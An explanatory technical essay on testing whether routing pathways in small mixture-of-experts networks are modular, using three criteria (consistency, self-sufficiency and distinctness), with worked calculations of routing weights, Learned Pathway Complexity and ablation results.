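# Judging whether pathways in neural networks are modular: consistency, self-sufficiency and distinctness

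## What a pathway is and what the three criteria ask

A pathway in a neural network is the combination of components that the network uses for a particular task or group of tasks. Many networks have no obvious pathways, because every input passes through every component. Others have a switching mechanism that sends different inputs through different components, so researchers can record the route each input takes. A recorded route may correspond to a real module, a part of the network that does a certain job and could do it alone, or it may be an accident of training that has little to do with which components do the work. *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (Cook, Akarca and colleagues, 2025) proposes three criteria for telling these cases apart: consistency, self-sufficiency and distinctness.

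### Experts, routers and routing weights

The networks discussed here are mixture-of-experts models. A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes the output of the layer before it. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single block of neurons in an ordinary layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router, another network that computes how much each expert contributes for a given input. Engineers use this design mostly in large language models, where leaving most of the experts idle saves computation.

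A layer might have three experts: a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged, a small expert with 16 neurons and a large expert with 32. For a given input, the router might produce raw scores of 1.00, 1.33 and 0.82, in that order. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The shares here are 0.31 for the skip connection, 0.43 for the small expert and 0.26 for the large one. These shares, called routing weights, are always positive and add up to 1.

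The layer then multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds up the products. Real outputs are long lists of numbers, but suppose for simplicity that each expert outputs a single number: 2.0 from the skip connection, 1.0 from the small expert and −1.0 from the large one. The layer's output is then 0.31 × 2.0 + 0.43 × 1.0 + 0.26 × (−1.0) = 0.79. The next layer receives only this total, without the separate products.

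The weights change with the input. *Brain-Like Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (Cook, Akarca and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract on the same project, gives two example sets of weights for a layer of this kind. The layer mostly passes its input along when the weights are 0.61, 0.34 and 0.05, and relies mostly on the large expert when they are 0.02, 0.18 and 0.80.

Softmax never produces an exact zero, so every expert contributes something to every output, and which experts belong to a pathway depends on a cut-off that the researcher picks. With a cut-off of 0.10, the weights 0.61, 0.34 and 0.05 describe a route through the skip connection and the small expert. With a cut-off of 0.01, the route includes all three experts, so the term "route" is not very informative. Many language models avoid this problem by keeping only the few highest weights for each input and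 setting the rest to zero.

A pathway spans all the layers. If we count only the expert with the highest weight in each layer, a model with three layers of three experts has 27 possible routes, from one that skips every layer to one that uses the large expert throughout. The route can change within a single trial. Cook and colleagues plot a trial in which one of their models receives a value and has to report it after a delay. The model relies on the skip connections during the delay, then shifts to the small experts in layers 1 and 2 for the response, keeping the skip connection in layer 3. A full description of a task's pathway therefore has to show how the route changes over time.

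Pathways can also overlap. The same small expert in layer 1 may serve dozens of tasks by combining with different experts in later layers. Each function then corresponds to a combination of experts, and any one of those experts may serve many other functions too. This differs from the everyday picture of a module as a sealed box with one function.

### Structural and functional modularity

A network can be modular in structure or in function. It is structurally modular if its neurons form groups with many connections within each group and few between groups. It is functionally modular if different groups do different jobs. A mixture-of-experts model is structurally modular by design, because no neuron in one expert connects directly to a neuron in another, and the experts' outputs are combined only in a weighted sum. Whether it is also functionally modular depends on training, which may leave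 three separate experts each doing a third of every job.

This is an open concern about mixture-of-experts models in general. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough* (2022) notes that nobody had established whether the performance gains of such systems come from good specialisation. Cook and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the specialisation designers expect of experts is limited in practice.

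*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* presents a language model that gained its modular structure and its division of labour in separate steps. Its designers first partitioned the layers of an existing language model into four expert modules, which they matched to brain networks for functions such as language, logic and social reasoning. The division of labour came from further training with a curriculum meant to make each module specialise. The evidence offered for it is an ablation, which means disabling part of a trained network to see what changes. Performance drops substantially when a module is removed, which could not have been seen from the wiring alone.

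A network with no router or visible partition can in principle still be functionally modular, but the researcher has to find its parts before testing them.

The three criteria are about functional modularity. Cook and colleagues compare models that all have the same layers and experts, so any difference in their results must come from training, not architecture.

### Where the criteria come from

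The criteria come from neuroscience. Brain regions differ in cell types, connectivity and function, and they work together in groups that change with the task. Cook and colleagues give as examples the ventral and dorsal visual streams (roughly, the routes for recognising objects and for locating them), the Multiple-Demand network (cortical regions that become active in almost any difficult task), and interactions between the cortex and the regions beneath it during learning. The researchers wanted to know whether regions that differ in these ways form such groups on their own or need extra constraints to do so.

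A model with experts of unequal size is a convenient place to look for an answer. But "did pathways form?" is an empty question if any routing pattern counts as a pathway, since a router always produces some pattern. The researchers needed a definition that a network could fail to meet. Cook and colleagues set these requirements:

1. **Consistency.** When two models learn the same tasks, they should have "structurally similar pathways".
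2. **Self-sufficiency.** After the removal of experts outside a pathway, the model's overall performance "should remain largely intact".
3. **Distinctness.** "Several different pathways should be reused to solve groups of similar tasks".

Consistency is a property of a training procedure, so testing it requires more than one model. If the tasks themselves favour a certain division of labour, models that start from different random weights should arrive at similar divisions, whereas routing that is an accident of the starting weights should differ each time.

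Self-sufficiency is a property of a single trained model. It is the only criterion whose definition requires an intervention, because the researcher has to remove experts and measure what the model can still do. Consistency and distinctness can both be assessed from recordings of the intact network, which makes them easier to test but leaves open whether the recorded weights have much to do with the computation.

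Distinctness requires that there be several pathways and that each serve a group of similar tasks. A network that sent all its tasks down one route would fail the first condition, while one with a separate route for every task would fail the second, even though it would look highly specialised in a plot of the routing weights.

None of the definitions sets a numerical threshold, so it is unclear how similar "structurally similar" is or how much loss "largely intact" allows. Cook and colleagues mostly deal with this by training a plain version of the model and a modified version, then checking whether the modified one does clearly better on each criterion. This is a sensible way to find out which training methods encourage pathways, but it is less helpful to someone who has one network and wants to know whether it meets the criteria.

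The conference abstract uses a shorter definition. Cook and colleagues test for pathways by replicability alone, "for brevity", which amounts to the consistency criterion. The models in the abstract also lack expert dropout, the training method that the longer paper introduces to make pathways self-sufficient. The abstract's finding that pathways developed therefore means that routing was similar across training runs, not that the routes could work alone.

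### The models and the tasks

The models are small. Each has three layers, and each layer holds the three experts from the example above: a skip connection and two recurrent networks, one with 16 neurons and one with 32. Recurrent networks, here gated recurrent units (GRUs), carry a memory from one moment to the next, which the tasks require. The experts in large language models are usually feedforward networks, which have no such memory. Cook and colleagues chose recurrent experts so that each could be treated as a standalone model or a brain region.

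The router in each layer is also a recurrent network, and with 64 neurons it is larger than either of the layer's experts. The paper doesn't discuss this at length, but it limits what the criteria can cover, because all three concern the experts. When a researcher removes the experts outside a pathway, the router stays. It still has its own memory, receives the input and adjusts the mixture at every moment, so it could be doing part of the task. A self-sufficient pathway can therefore work without the other experts, but nobody has shown that it can work without the router.

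The tasks come from Mod-Cog, a set of 82 short exercises modelled on laboratory tests of cognition. Mod-Cog extends 20 tasks from an earlier collection called NeuroGym. Some of the modified tasks require the model to account for the length of a delay, and others require a response that drifts over time. A typical task runs for 0.8 to 3 seconds of simulated time, and the model receives an input every 100 milliseconds. While a fixation signal is on, the correct output is zero. When the signal turns off, the model must choose among 16 possible output values.

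In the simplest task, the model immediately outputs the value that appears in either of two stimulus channels. In the Go task, it must wait until fixation ends before responding. In a decision-making task, the model receives several brief, noisy stimuli and outputs the value that was strongest on average in one channel while ignoring the other. A companion task reverses the roles of the channels. Other variants insert a delay, so the model has to hold information in memory, or require an answer that shifts steadily to the left. Many of the tasks are therefore similar, which the distinctness criterion requires because without groups of similar tasks, there would be no tasks across which a pathway could be reused.

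At every timestep the input also includes a label that identifies the current task. The label starts as a list of 82 numbers, all zero except one, and the model compresses it to 16 learned numbers before the first layer. The first router can therefore route by task without having to infer the task from the stimuli. If task-specific pathways fail to form even with this label, that is fairly strong evidence that they do not form automatically. Success is weaker evidence about what a language model would do, because a language model gets no such label with its text.

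Training takes 10,000 steps, and each step includes an average of about 27 trials of every task. Training one model takes around an hour on one modest graphics processor, so Cook and colleagues were able to do 180 training runs in all. For the consistency test, they trained 20 models per configuration, each from its own random starting weights.

After training, each model performs 50 trials of each task while the researchers record the routing weight of every expert at every timestep. Three experts in each of three layers give nine weights per timestep, or about 180 for an average trial of 20 timesteps. The consistency and distinctness tests both use recordings like these but condense them differently. For consistency, the researchers reduce each task to a single number that reflects how much the model uses its larger experts. For distinctness, they keep the experts and layers separate and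 average the weights within three phases of the trial: before the stimulus, during it, and during the response. The self-sufficiency test also uses 50 trials per task, but the researchers block the low-weighted experts and score the model's answers.

The comparison is between two models. The baseline model learns the tasks and nothing else: its training contains no incentive to use one expert rather than another. The Mixture-of-Pathways model has the same architecture and three additions to its training:

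- a routing cost, which penalises the model for using larger experts
- a scaling of that cost by task performance, so that the penalty is light while the model still does a task badly
- expert dropout, which switches off experts with low routing weight at random during training

The routing cost imitates the energy budget of a brain. The scaling keeps the model from reducing that cost by skipping every expert and never learning the tasks. Expert dropout trains the model to work without the experts that contribute little. Cook and colleagues added the routing cost and its scaling after the baseline model failed on consistency, and expert dropout after it failed on self-sufficiency. The criteria therefore served as design targets as well as tests. The final model's success shows that training can produce pathways of this kind, but not that they arise in networks trained without such additions.

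### Why one criterion cannot stand in for another

Cook and colleagues describe their procedure as three independent tests, and say that a single metric for the degree of pathway formation would be preferable. But any two of the criteria can hold while the third fails, as three imagined networks show. All three networks have the layers described above and perform their tasks well.

Suppose a network learns the same routing in every training run. Each layer gives the skip connection, small expert and large expert weights of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 on easy tasks, and 0.10, 0.88 and 0.02 on hard tasks. The routing is consistent because it is the same across runs, and distinct because each group of tasks has its own pattern. But removing the large expert makes accuracy collapse on all tasks, even though its weight of 0.02 makes it look unimportant.

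This can happen because a routing weight multiplies an expert's output and does not measure its effect. If the skip connection and the small expert both emit values around 1 while the large expert emits 50, then on an easy task where the large expert's routing weight is 0.02, it adds 0.02 × 50 = 1.0 to the layer's output, and the other two together add 0.98. The large expert supplies about half of the total despite its small weight. The architecture of Cook and colleagues allows this, since their recurrent experts use an activation function with no upper limit (the usual choice for a GRU keeps outputs between −1 and 1). Even a contribution that really is small can be indispensable if later layers depend on it. Cook and colleagues likewise describe routing patterns that replicate but rely on all the experts as "not yet pathways".

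Now take a network that gives the large expert in each layer a weight of 0.98 for all 82 tasks, and does so in every run. Removing the other experts costs almost nothing. The route is self-sufficient, and it is the same in every run, so it is consistent as well. But there is only one of it. This is an ordinary network with some spare parts attached, and knowing which route it uses tells a researcher nothing about how it handles one task as opposed to another. (It would also confuse the standard measurement. Cook and colleagues assess consistency by correlating values across tasks, and a correlation needs tasks that differ. Where all the tasks have the same value it is undefined, and where they differ only by noise it will come out near zero, although the runs agree completely.)

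The remaining case is a network that has several self-sufficient pathways but divides its tasks among them differently in each training run. In one run, tasks with a delay go through the large expert in layer 1 and the others go through the small one. In the next, the large expert handles the tasks with a drifting response, and a delay doesn't affect which expert a task uses. Both divisions group similar tasks together, because the tasks resemble each other in more than one respect, and in both runs each pathway still works when the unused experts are removed. Each model therefore satisfies self-sufficiency and distinctness, but the two together fail consistency.

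The routes in this last network still seem real. Within either model, the finding about which tasks use the large expert is true, and an ablation would confirm it. But the finding does not carry over to the other model, so each model has to be mapped separately. This lack of consistency means that the tasks do not determine the division of labour. That is a problem for a theory of how brains come to have their pathways, but less of a problem for an engineer who only needs to understand the one model in use.

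The wording of the criterion does not settle a milder version of the case. Suppose two runs both separate the delay tasks from the rest, but one run sends them through the large expert and the other through the small one. The task groups match but the experts do not, so it is unclear whether the pathways are "structurally similar". The question at least has a clear meaning when the experts differ in size, because the large expert in one model is the natural counterpart of the large expert in the other. If all the experts are the same size, their numbering is arbitrary, and a researcher has to decide which expert corresponds to which before comparing the pathways.

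## Testing whether separately trained models develop the same pathways

For the consistency test, Cook and colleagues measure how heavily a model relies on its larger experts for each task. This number, called Learned Pathway Complexity (LPC), spares them from having to match experts between models. The test has four steps:

1. Train several models on the same tasks, each from its own random starting weights.
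2. Record the routing weights while every trained model performs every task, and compute the LPC of each task. With 82 tasks, this gives 82 numbers per model.
3. For every pair of models, correlate the 82 numbers of one with the 82 numbers of the other.
4. Average the correlations.

A correlation near 1 means that tasks with a high LPC in one model also have a high LPC in the other. A correlation near 0 means that one model's values don't help predict the other's, and a negative correlation means that tasks with a high LPC in one model tend to have a low LPC in the other.

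The runs should differ in both their starting weights and the order of their training data. Otherwise, they might develop the same pathways partly because they saw the same data in the same order. Programs usually derive both the weights and the order from a single number, the random seed, so changing the seed changes both.

### Computing LPC

For one layer at one moment, multiply each expert's routing weight by the square of its size in neurons, then add up the results. A skip connection has size 0. The example layer from the previous section, with weights of 0.31, 0.43 and 0.26, has an LPC of

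0.31 × 0² + 0.43 × 16² + 0.26 × 32² = 0 + 110.1 + 266.2 = 376.3.

For a whole task, the sum covers the experts in all layers, and the researcher averages it over the task's timesteps:

LPCᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ wᵢⱼₜ sⱼ²

Here wᵢⱼₜ is the routing weight of expert j at timestep t of task i, sⱼ is the size of that expert, and T is the number of timesteps. In the three-layer models, LPC can range from 0, when every layer passes its input straight through, to 3 × 32² = 3,072. Equal weights for all nine experts would give an LPC of 1,280.

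Squaring makes the large expert count four times as much as the small one, although it has only twice as many neurons. In the example, the large expert has the lowest weight of the three but supplies 71% of the LPC.

### The routing cost

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. The baseline model's loss penalizes any output other than zero during fixation and wrong answers during the response. It doesn't depend on which experts the model uses, so if either the large or the small expert can solve a task, the random starting weights may well determine which one the model uses.

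With the routing cost added, the loss becomes

fixation error + Σᵢ (response errorᵢ + α Σₜ Σⱼ wᵢⱼₜ sⱼ²).

The double sum is the same quantity as LPC before averaging over time, so the penalty for each task is roughly proportional to its LPC. The constant α scales this penalty. If α is too high, the model skips every expert and solves no tasks. If it is too low, the model solves the tasks, but the penalty does little to limit its use of experts. Cook and colleagues used α = 0.00001 in all their experiments.

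This version applies the full penalty from the start of training, when the model cannot yet do any of the tasks. Performance scaling fixes this by dividing each task's penalty by its response error times its number of response timesteps (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). Take a task with 10 response timesteps and an LPC of 1,000. Without scaling, the penalty is 0.00001 × 10 × 1,000 = 0.1, however well the model performs. With scaling, a model that guesses among the 16 possible answers has a response error of about 2.77, so the penalty is 0.1 / (10 × 2.77) = 0.0036. Once the error has fallen to 0.05, the penalty is 0.1 / (10 × 0.05) = 0.2, more than fifty times larger. The pressure to use smaller experts therefore comes mostly after the model has learned the task.

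### Results over 20 training runs

With 20 models per configuration there are 190 pairs. The table gives the mean correlation over those pairs and its square.

| Model | Mean correlation | Square of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| With routing cost | 0.15 | 2% |
| With routing cost and performance scaling | 0.71 | 50% |
| Mixture-of-Pathways (expert dropout added) | 0.51 | 26% |

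The routing cost alone has little effect, and most of the improvement comes from scaling it. A likely reason is that an unscaled cost pushes tasks toward small experts before the model has learned them, and which tasks this harms most depends on the starting weights. Expert dropout then lowers the agreement, but Cook and colleagues accept this because dropout makes the pathways self-sufficient.

When the correlation between two models' LPC values is 0.51, one model's values predict only about 26% (0.51 squared) of the variance in the other's. If the values follow a normal distribution, two randomly chosen tasks will rank in the same order by LPC in both models about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.71, this rises to 75%.

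But 26% also understates what the runs have in common, because it measures how well one noisy list predicts another. If each run's values consist of a pattern common to all runs plus deviations peculiar to that run, the correlation between two runs equals the share of each run's variance that the common pattern accounts for, which here is 51%. Averaging the LPC values of 20 such runs would recover the common pattern quite accurately. So a correlation of 0.51 is good evidence that the training procedure makes some arrangements more likely than others, but a researcher who has mapped one model still knows rather little about the next.

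The 190 correlations are not independent, because each run appears in 19 pairs and one unusual run affects all 19 of its correlations. If 19 runs correlated with each other at 0.57 and the twentieth correlated with none of them, the mean would be 0.51. A significance test that treats the pairs as independent will give p-values that are too small. A better method resamples whole runs. It draws 20 runs at random with replacement, recomputes the mean over the pairs of different runs, and repeats this a few thousand times to measure how much the mean varies. Cook and colleagues report p < 0.0001 for the difference between the Mixture-of-Pathways model and the baseline. With means of 0.51 and 0.03, a stricter test would probably reach the same conclusion.

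Different patterns of agreement between runs can also produce the same mean correlation. Suppose the runs fall into two groups of ten, with perfect agreement within each group and none between them. Of the 190 pairs, 90 would have a correlation of 1 and 100 a correlation of 0, for a mean of 0.47. That is close to the result for the Mixture-of-Pathways model, but in this example training leads to one of two distinct arrangements rather than to variations on a single one. A plot of the full 20-by-20 table of correlations, with similar runs next to each other, would distinguish these cases.

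A mean near zero is ambiguous in the same way. In the conference abstract, Cook and colleagues say the baseline's correlations over five runs vary from pair to pair. If some are strongly positive and others strongly negative, the runs may group the tasks in the same way but use the large and small experts in opposite roles, even though the mean is only 0.03.

### What LPC leaves out

LPC compresses nine weights at every timestep into one number per task, so very different routes can have the same LPC. Suppose one model gives the skip connection, small expert and large expert in a layer weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0, while another gives them 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The first model's LPC is 0.8 × 256 = 204.8, and the second's is 0.2 × 1,024 = 204.8, even though the first relies mostly on the small expert and the second never uses it.

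Summing over layers also loses information, because a model that uses its small expert only in layer 1 has the same LPC as one that uses it only in layer 3. Averaging over time makes it impossible to tell whether a model used its large expert heavily for a moment or lightly throughout. Equal LPC values therefore don't show that two pathways have the same structure, which is what the consistency criterion is about.

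A further problem for the modified models is that the routing cost penalises LPC, so training pushes every run to lower the LPC of each task as far as the task allows. Hard tasks presumably allow less of a reduction than easy ones, so the runs could end up with similar rankings simply because the same tasks are hard for all of them, even if they use quite different combinations of experts.

Cook and colleagues report some evidence for this in the conference abstract. They compare LPC with task difficulty, measured as the number of training steps a separate recurrent network needs to learn the task. With LPC averaged over five runs, its correlation with difficulty is 0.12 in the baseline model and 0.62 in the model with the routing cost and scaling.

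These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the agreement between runs difficulty can explain. A single run's values are noisier than an average over five, so they should correlate with difficulty at no more than about 0.62. If two runs had only difficulty in common, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with difficulty, or at most 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.38. The mean correlation in the larger set of runs was 0.71, so this measure of difficulty doesn't account for all of the agreement. The measure is imperfect, and a better one might account for more. A direct check would be to fit each run's LPC values to difficulty, subtract the fitted values and correlate what remains.

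Another point in LPC's favour is that the routing cost penalises the use of an expert equally on every task, so it doesn't rank the tasks. Any ranking that recurs across runs must come from the tasks and how the architecture handles them. LPC can also provide evidence that two models route differently. If they had the same routing weights for every task, their LPC values would be identical and therefore perfectly correlated, provided that the tasks differ from one another. A low correlation is therefore good evidence against identical routing, although a high one is only weak evidence for it.

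Task difficulty also matters. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that recurrent networks trained on the same task from different starting points reached a narrower range of solutions when the task was harder. This held whether the researchers added input and output channels, lengthened the delay over which the network had to remember something, or added objectives. If routing behaves the same way, pathways may be inconsistent on easy tasks because those tasks can be solved in many ways, and the same training procedure could produce more consistent pathways on harder ones.

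### Comparing whole routes

A more direct test keeps the experts and layers separate, as the distinctness test does, and averages the weights within each of the three phases of a trial. Nine experts in three phases give 27 numbers per task. This test would distinguish the two layers above that have equal LPC. Their overlap, calculated by adding up the smaller of the two weights for each expert, is 0.2, while identical routes would have an overlap of 1.

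Correlating the raw weights would exaggerate the agreement between runs. Under a routing cost, most models probably use their skip connections a lot on most tasks, so any two lists of weights will look similar even if they come from different tasks. Subtracting each expert's average over all tasks first leaves only the differences between tasks. These differences can then be compared to see whether the runs rely on the same layer for a given task. This comparison is particularly useful because the routing cost is the same for a small expert in layer 1 as for one in layer 3, so it cannot directly cause the runs to favor the same layer.

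These comparisons require the experts to correspond between runs. Size and layer settle the matter in the models of Cook and colleagues, but most language models have experts of equal size, so the researcher has to match them in some other way, for instance by how similarly they respond to the tasks. Suppose the correlations between the weights of three experts in run A and three in run B are as follows:

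| | B, expert 1 | B, expert 2 | B, expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, expert 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A, expert 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A, expert 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Matching each expert in run A to its best partner in run B gives an average of 0.8, but this matches experts 1 and 2 of run A to the same expert, expert 2 of run B, and leaves expert 1 of run B without a partner. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Here it pairs experts 1, 2 and 3 of run A with experts 2, 1 and 3 of run B, for an average of 0.63. The one-to-one average better measures whether two runs divide their work in the same way.

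*PRISM* (2026) applies this method to a mixture-of-experts vision model that combines several existing models, called teachers. The paper uses Hungarian matching to align each run to the first, then compares heatmaps of how often the data associated with each teacher reached each expert. The runs were qualitatively similar, with clearly separate groups of experts for the teachers in the early and middle layers and more sharing in the deepest layer. The heatmaps show this pattern well, but they don't show how much of the resemblance between runs comes from the matching itself.

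Matching the experts between two runs can greatly inflate their measured agreement. With eight experts there are 40,320 possible pairings, and the algorithm picks the best one, so even unrelated runs will look somewhat alike after matching. The simplest safeguard is to match the experts on half of the tasks and measure agreement on the other half.

Another approach, which needs no matching, is to compute the distance between the routes of each pair of tasks within a run, then correlate these distances between runs. With 82 tasks, each run has 82 × 81 / 2 = 3,321 distances. Renumbering the experts doesn't change them, and the comparison also works for models with different numbers of experts.

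Correlating the distances between tasks across runs can also give a very different answer from correlating LPC. Suppose one run gives weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to the delay tasks and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to the others, and a second run swaps them. The LPC is 844.8 for the delay tasks and 307.2 for the rest in the first run, and the reverse in the second, so the correlation between the runs is −1. The distances between tasks are identical in the two runs, so their correlation is +1. Both results are right, because the runs group the tasks in the same way but assign the groups to different experts. Someone studying why brains give hard tasks to larger regions will care about which expert a task uses, while someone studying how a network sorts its tasks may only need the groups, so it would be best to report both correlations.

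### Chance levels and ceilings

Each of these measures needs a chance level, which the researcher can estimate by shuffling the task labels in one run, recomputing the agreement and repeating this many times. For 82 unrelated values, about 95% of the shuffled correlations will lie between −0.22 and 0.22, so a correlation of 0.15 between two runs could easily arise by chance. For distance matrices, the researcher has to shuffle the rows and columns in the same order, because the 3,321 distances involve only 82 tasks. Many Mod-Cog tasks are variants of one another, so the effective number of tasks is even smaller. A stricter control would keep variants together by shuffling whole families of tasks.

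The shuffle also detects a trivial form of agreement. Some models use hash routing, where a fixed rule assigns inputs to experts instead of a learned router. If the rule depends only on a word's position in the text, every run will route position 12 the same way, and the runs will agree perfectly. But a task in one run will match a different task of the same length in another run just as well, so shuffling the labels does not change the agreement. This agreement comes from the model's design and is not evidence that the tasks shaped the pathways.

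The highest attainable agreement matters too. Each LPC value is an estimate from 50 trials, and noise in the estimates lowers the correlation between runs. To measure the noise, compute the LPC values of one model twice, from the odd-numbered trials and from the even-numbered trials, and correlate the two lists. If the result is 0.95, a correlation of 0.51 between runs corresponds to about 0.51 / 0.95 = 0.54 without the noise. If it is 0.60, the corrected value is 0.85, and the runs agree far better than they seemed to. (The correction is slightly too generous, because each half contains only 25 trials.)

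This check matters most for a model that appears to fail. If the baseline model treats all its tasks almost alike, the small differences between their LPC values may be mostly noise, and a correlation of 0.03 would be uninformative. A plot in Cook and colleagues' conference abstract gives some reason to look into this. It shows the baseline's LPC values, averaged over five runs, on an axis from roughly 1,200 to 1,600, not far from the 1,280 that equal weights would give. But averaging over runs that disagree also narrows the range. Only the comparison of odd and even trials within single runs can show whether the baseline's LPC values differ reliably between tasks, in a pattern that changes from run to run, or hardly differ at all.

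### Experts with similar roles in language models

Training a large language model 20 times is too expensive for most researchers, so evidence on consistency in language models comes mostly from small ones. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) compared models with 76 to 84 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each model had eight layers of 1,024 single-neuron experts.

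"Equifinality" means that different arrangements reach the same result. The researchers trained models with five variants of the same routing method and found almost no difference in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. Over 15 runs, perplexity stayed between 33.93 and 34.72. In single runs, a router with random, frozen settings reached 35.03 and hash routing reached 36.04. If routing that ignores the text raises perplexity so little, the pressure to find a particular division of labour must be weak, at least in models like these. This fits with the baseline model of Cook and colleagues, which also learned its tasks without developing a consistent routing pattern.

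Ternovtsii and Bilak then examined whether separately trained models develop experts with similar roles. They compared only one pair of runs, with different seeds, for each of two designs. For every expert, they listed the 20 vocabulary words that its output favours most, then found the expert in the other run with the most similar list. They scored similarity as the number of words on both lists divided by the number of distinct words across the two. The best matches averaged 0.15 in one design and 0.13 in the other, or about five shared words out of 20.

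The paper describes the overlap in these scores as 500 times above random, based on a chance level of 0.0003. This overstates the difference, because 0.0003 is the expected score for one random pair of experts, while each reported score is the best of 1,024 candidates. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 words, the best of 1,024 random lists will usually share one word with a given list, for a score of about 0.03. The observed overlap is therefore around five times chance. That is still a clear difference, although real experts may favour common words, which would raise the chance level further. Several experts in one run may also share the same best match in the other, because the matching is not one-to-one.

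The weights inside the experts, as opposed to the routing weights, looked unrelated. The best matches had an average similarity of 0.107, where identical directions score 1 and random vectors would score about 0.116. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that different runs develop overlapping functions through entirely different weights.

The result about weights is less striking than it sounds, because nothing makes two separately trained networks use the same internal coordinates. The 40th number in one network's hidden state may play the role of the 700th in the other's, so two experts that do exactly the same job can have weights that look unrelated. The word lists don't have this problem, because both models use the same vocabulary. To compare the weights fairly, a researcher would first have to align the two networks. Ternovtsii and Bilak cite work by Tran and colleagues, who found that separately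 trained mixture-of-experts models of the same design are closely related once their parts are suitably reordered.

The study also provides little evidence about pathways, because two models can have similar experts but use them differently. Testing consistency would require matching the experts across models and then checking, layer by layer, whether the same texts reach the matched experts.

### Agreement between inputs in a single run

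The consistency criterion compares pathways across separately trained models. Several studies of language models instead measure how similar the routes of different inputs are within one trained model. These two kinds of comparison are easy to confuse because studies of both kinds report that pathways are similar or shared.

In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) studied grokking, in which a model improves on new problems long after its training error has levelled off. They used ten versions of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. For each input and each layer, they ranked the experts by average routing weight and kept experts from the top of the ranking until their weights added up to 0.7. They then joined the lists from all layers into a string of expert numbers for each input.

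They compared these strings by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. If one input uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in a layer and another uses experts 3, 1 and 8, that layer adds one substitution. Early in training the average distance was low, because most inputs took nearly the same route. It rose as the model memorised individual inputs, then fell after memorisation, while benchmark performance improved.

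Across four subject areas, the correlation between this distance and test accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98. These correlations are strong, but they come from at most ten versions of the model, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. The distance changes modestly, staying between roughly 525 and 555 in the plot for all areas together.

A second measure in the same study, called "pathway consistency", describes how smoothly one input's routing changes from layer to layer, not how well separate runs agree. Its sign needs checking before use. Under the published formula, lower values mean smoother routing, but Li and colleagues report that the measure rises with test accuracy and interpret this as smoother routing.

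*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) also compares inputs within one model. The researchers took pairs of sentences containing the same word and counted how many experts both uses of the word activated. The overlap was higher when the word had the same meaning in both sentences. They corrected the count for chance, which is necessary when models differ in their number of experts. If a layer picks 2 of 8 experts, two random choices share 0.5 experts on average. If it picks 8 of 256, they share 0.25. A common form of the correction subtracts the chance value from the observed overlap, then divides by the largest possible improvement over chance. For 2 of 8 experts and an observed overlap of 1.2, that gives (1.2 − 0.5) / (2 − 0.5) = 0.47. The same correction would be useful for comparing separate training runs, after matching their experts.

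Neither study tests consistency. A model can send all its mathematics problems down one route even if another training run would have split them among five. Li and colleagues' edit distance compares expert numbers, which are arbitrary, so it would not be meaningful between two runs unless their experts were first matched. They did train a second, smaller model, and found that its edit distances also fell after memorisation. Routes therefore became more similar within both models, but it remains open whether the two models group the same inputs together.

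## Testing whether a pathway works without the other experts

Routes can agree across runs and inputs even if the model depends on all its experts. The self-sufficiency test therefore removes the experts outside the pathway and measures what the model can still do.

The researcher chooses a threshold, blocks every expert whose routing weight is below it, and measures accuracy again on the same tasks. In a layer with weights of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, a threshold of 0.025 blocks only the last expert. Repeating this over a range of thresholds gives a curve of accuracy against threshold, which is more informative than a single result because no one threshold is the right one. With three experts per layer, the highest weight is always at least 1/3, so any threshold up to 1/3 leaves at least one expert in every layer.

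The curve should also show how many experts each threshold removes. If a model gives all its experts weights near 1/3, a threshold of 0.025 removes none of them, so accuracy necessarily stays the same. Two models can also lose different numbers of experts at the same threshold, so it is fairer to compare them when each has lost the same number.

Since the weights change during a trial, the researcher has to decide how long to block an expert. Blocking it only while its weight is low tests whether its small contributions matter. But a recurrent expert may keep updating its memory while it is blocked and pass the result on later, when its weight rises. To test whether a task needs the expert at all, the researcher has to remove it for the whole trial, and could use average weight to choose which experts to remove.

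### Results with and without expert dropout

Cook and colleagues compared a model trained without expert dropout to one trained with it, at a maximum dropout probability of 0.8. They added dropout to a model that already had the routing cost and its scaling, so the comparison should isolate the effect of dropout. These are the results at a threshold of 0.025:

| | Without dropout | With dropout |
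|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the intact model | 98.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy after blocking | 16.4% | 74.4% |
| Points lost | 81.8 | 11.4 |
| Share of accuracy retained | 17% | 87% |
| Share retained above chance | 11% | 86% |

In the last row, chance is 6.25%, the accuracy of guessing among 16 possible outputs. The caption of the paper's plot gives slightly different values. Accuracy after blocking is 15.1% without dropout, and with dropout it falls from 86.5% to 77.7%. By those figures, the model with dropout loses 8.8 points instead of 11.4, which doesn't change the conclusion.

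All three ways of expressing the loss agree here, but they can differ in other cases. A model with an intact accuracy of 20% can lose at most 20 points, so it may look robust even when it has lost nearly all its accuracy. Reporting the share of accuracy retained corrects for this. Subtracting chance matters most when the intact model's accuracy is not far above chance.

Dropout makes the intact model less accurate. The loss is 12.4 points in the table, but about 7 points based on the accuracies that Cook and colleagues report for each model variant (91.1% for the baseline, 90.1% without dropout and 83.0% for the full model).

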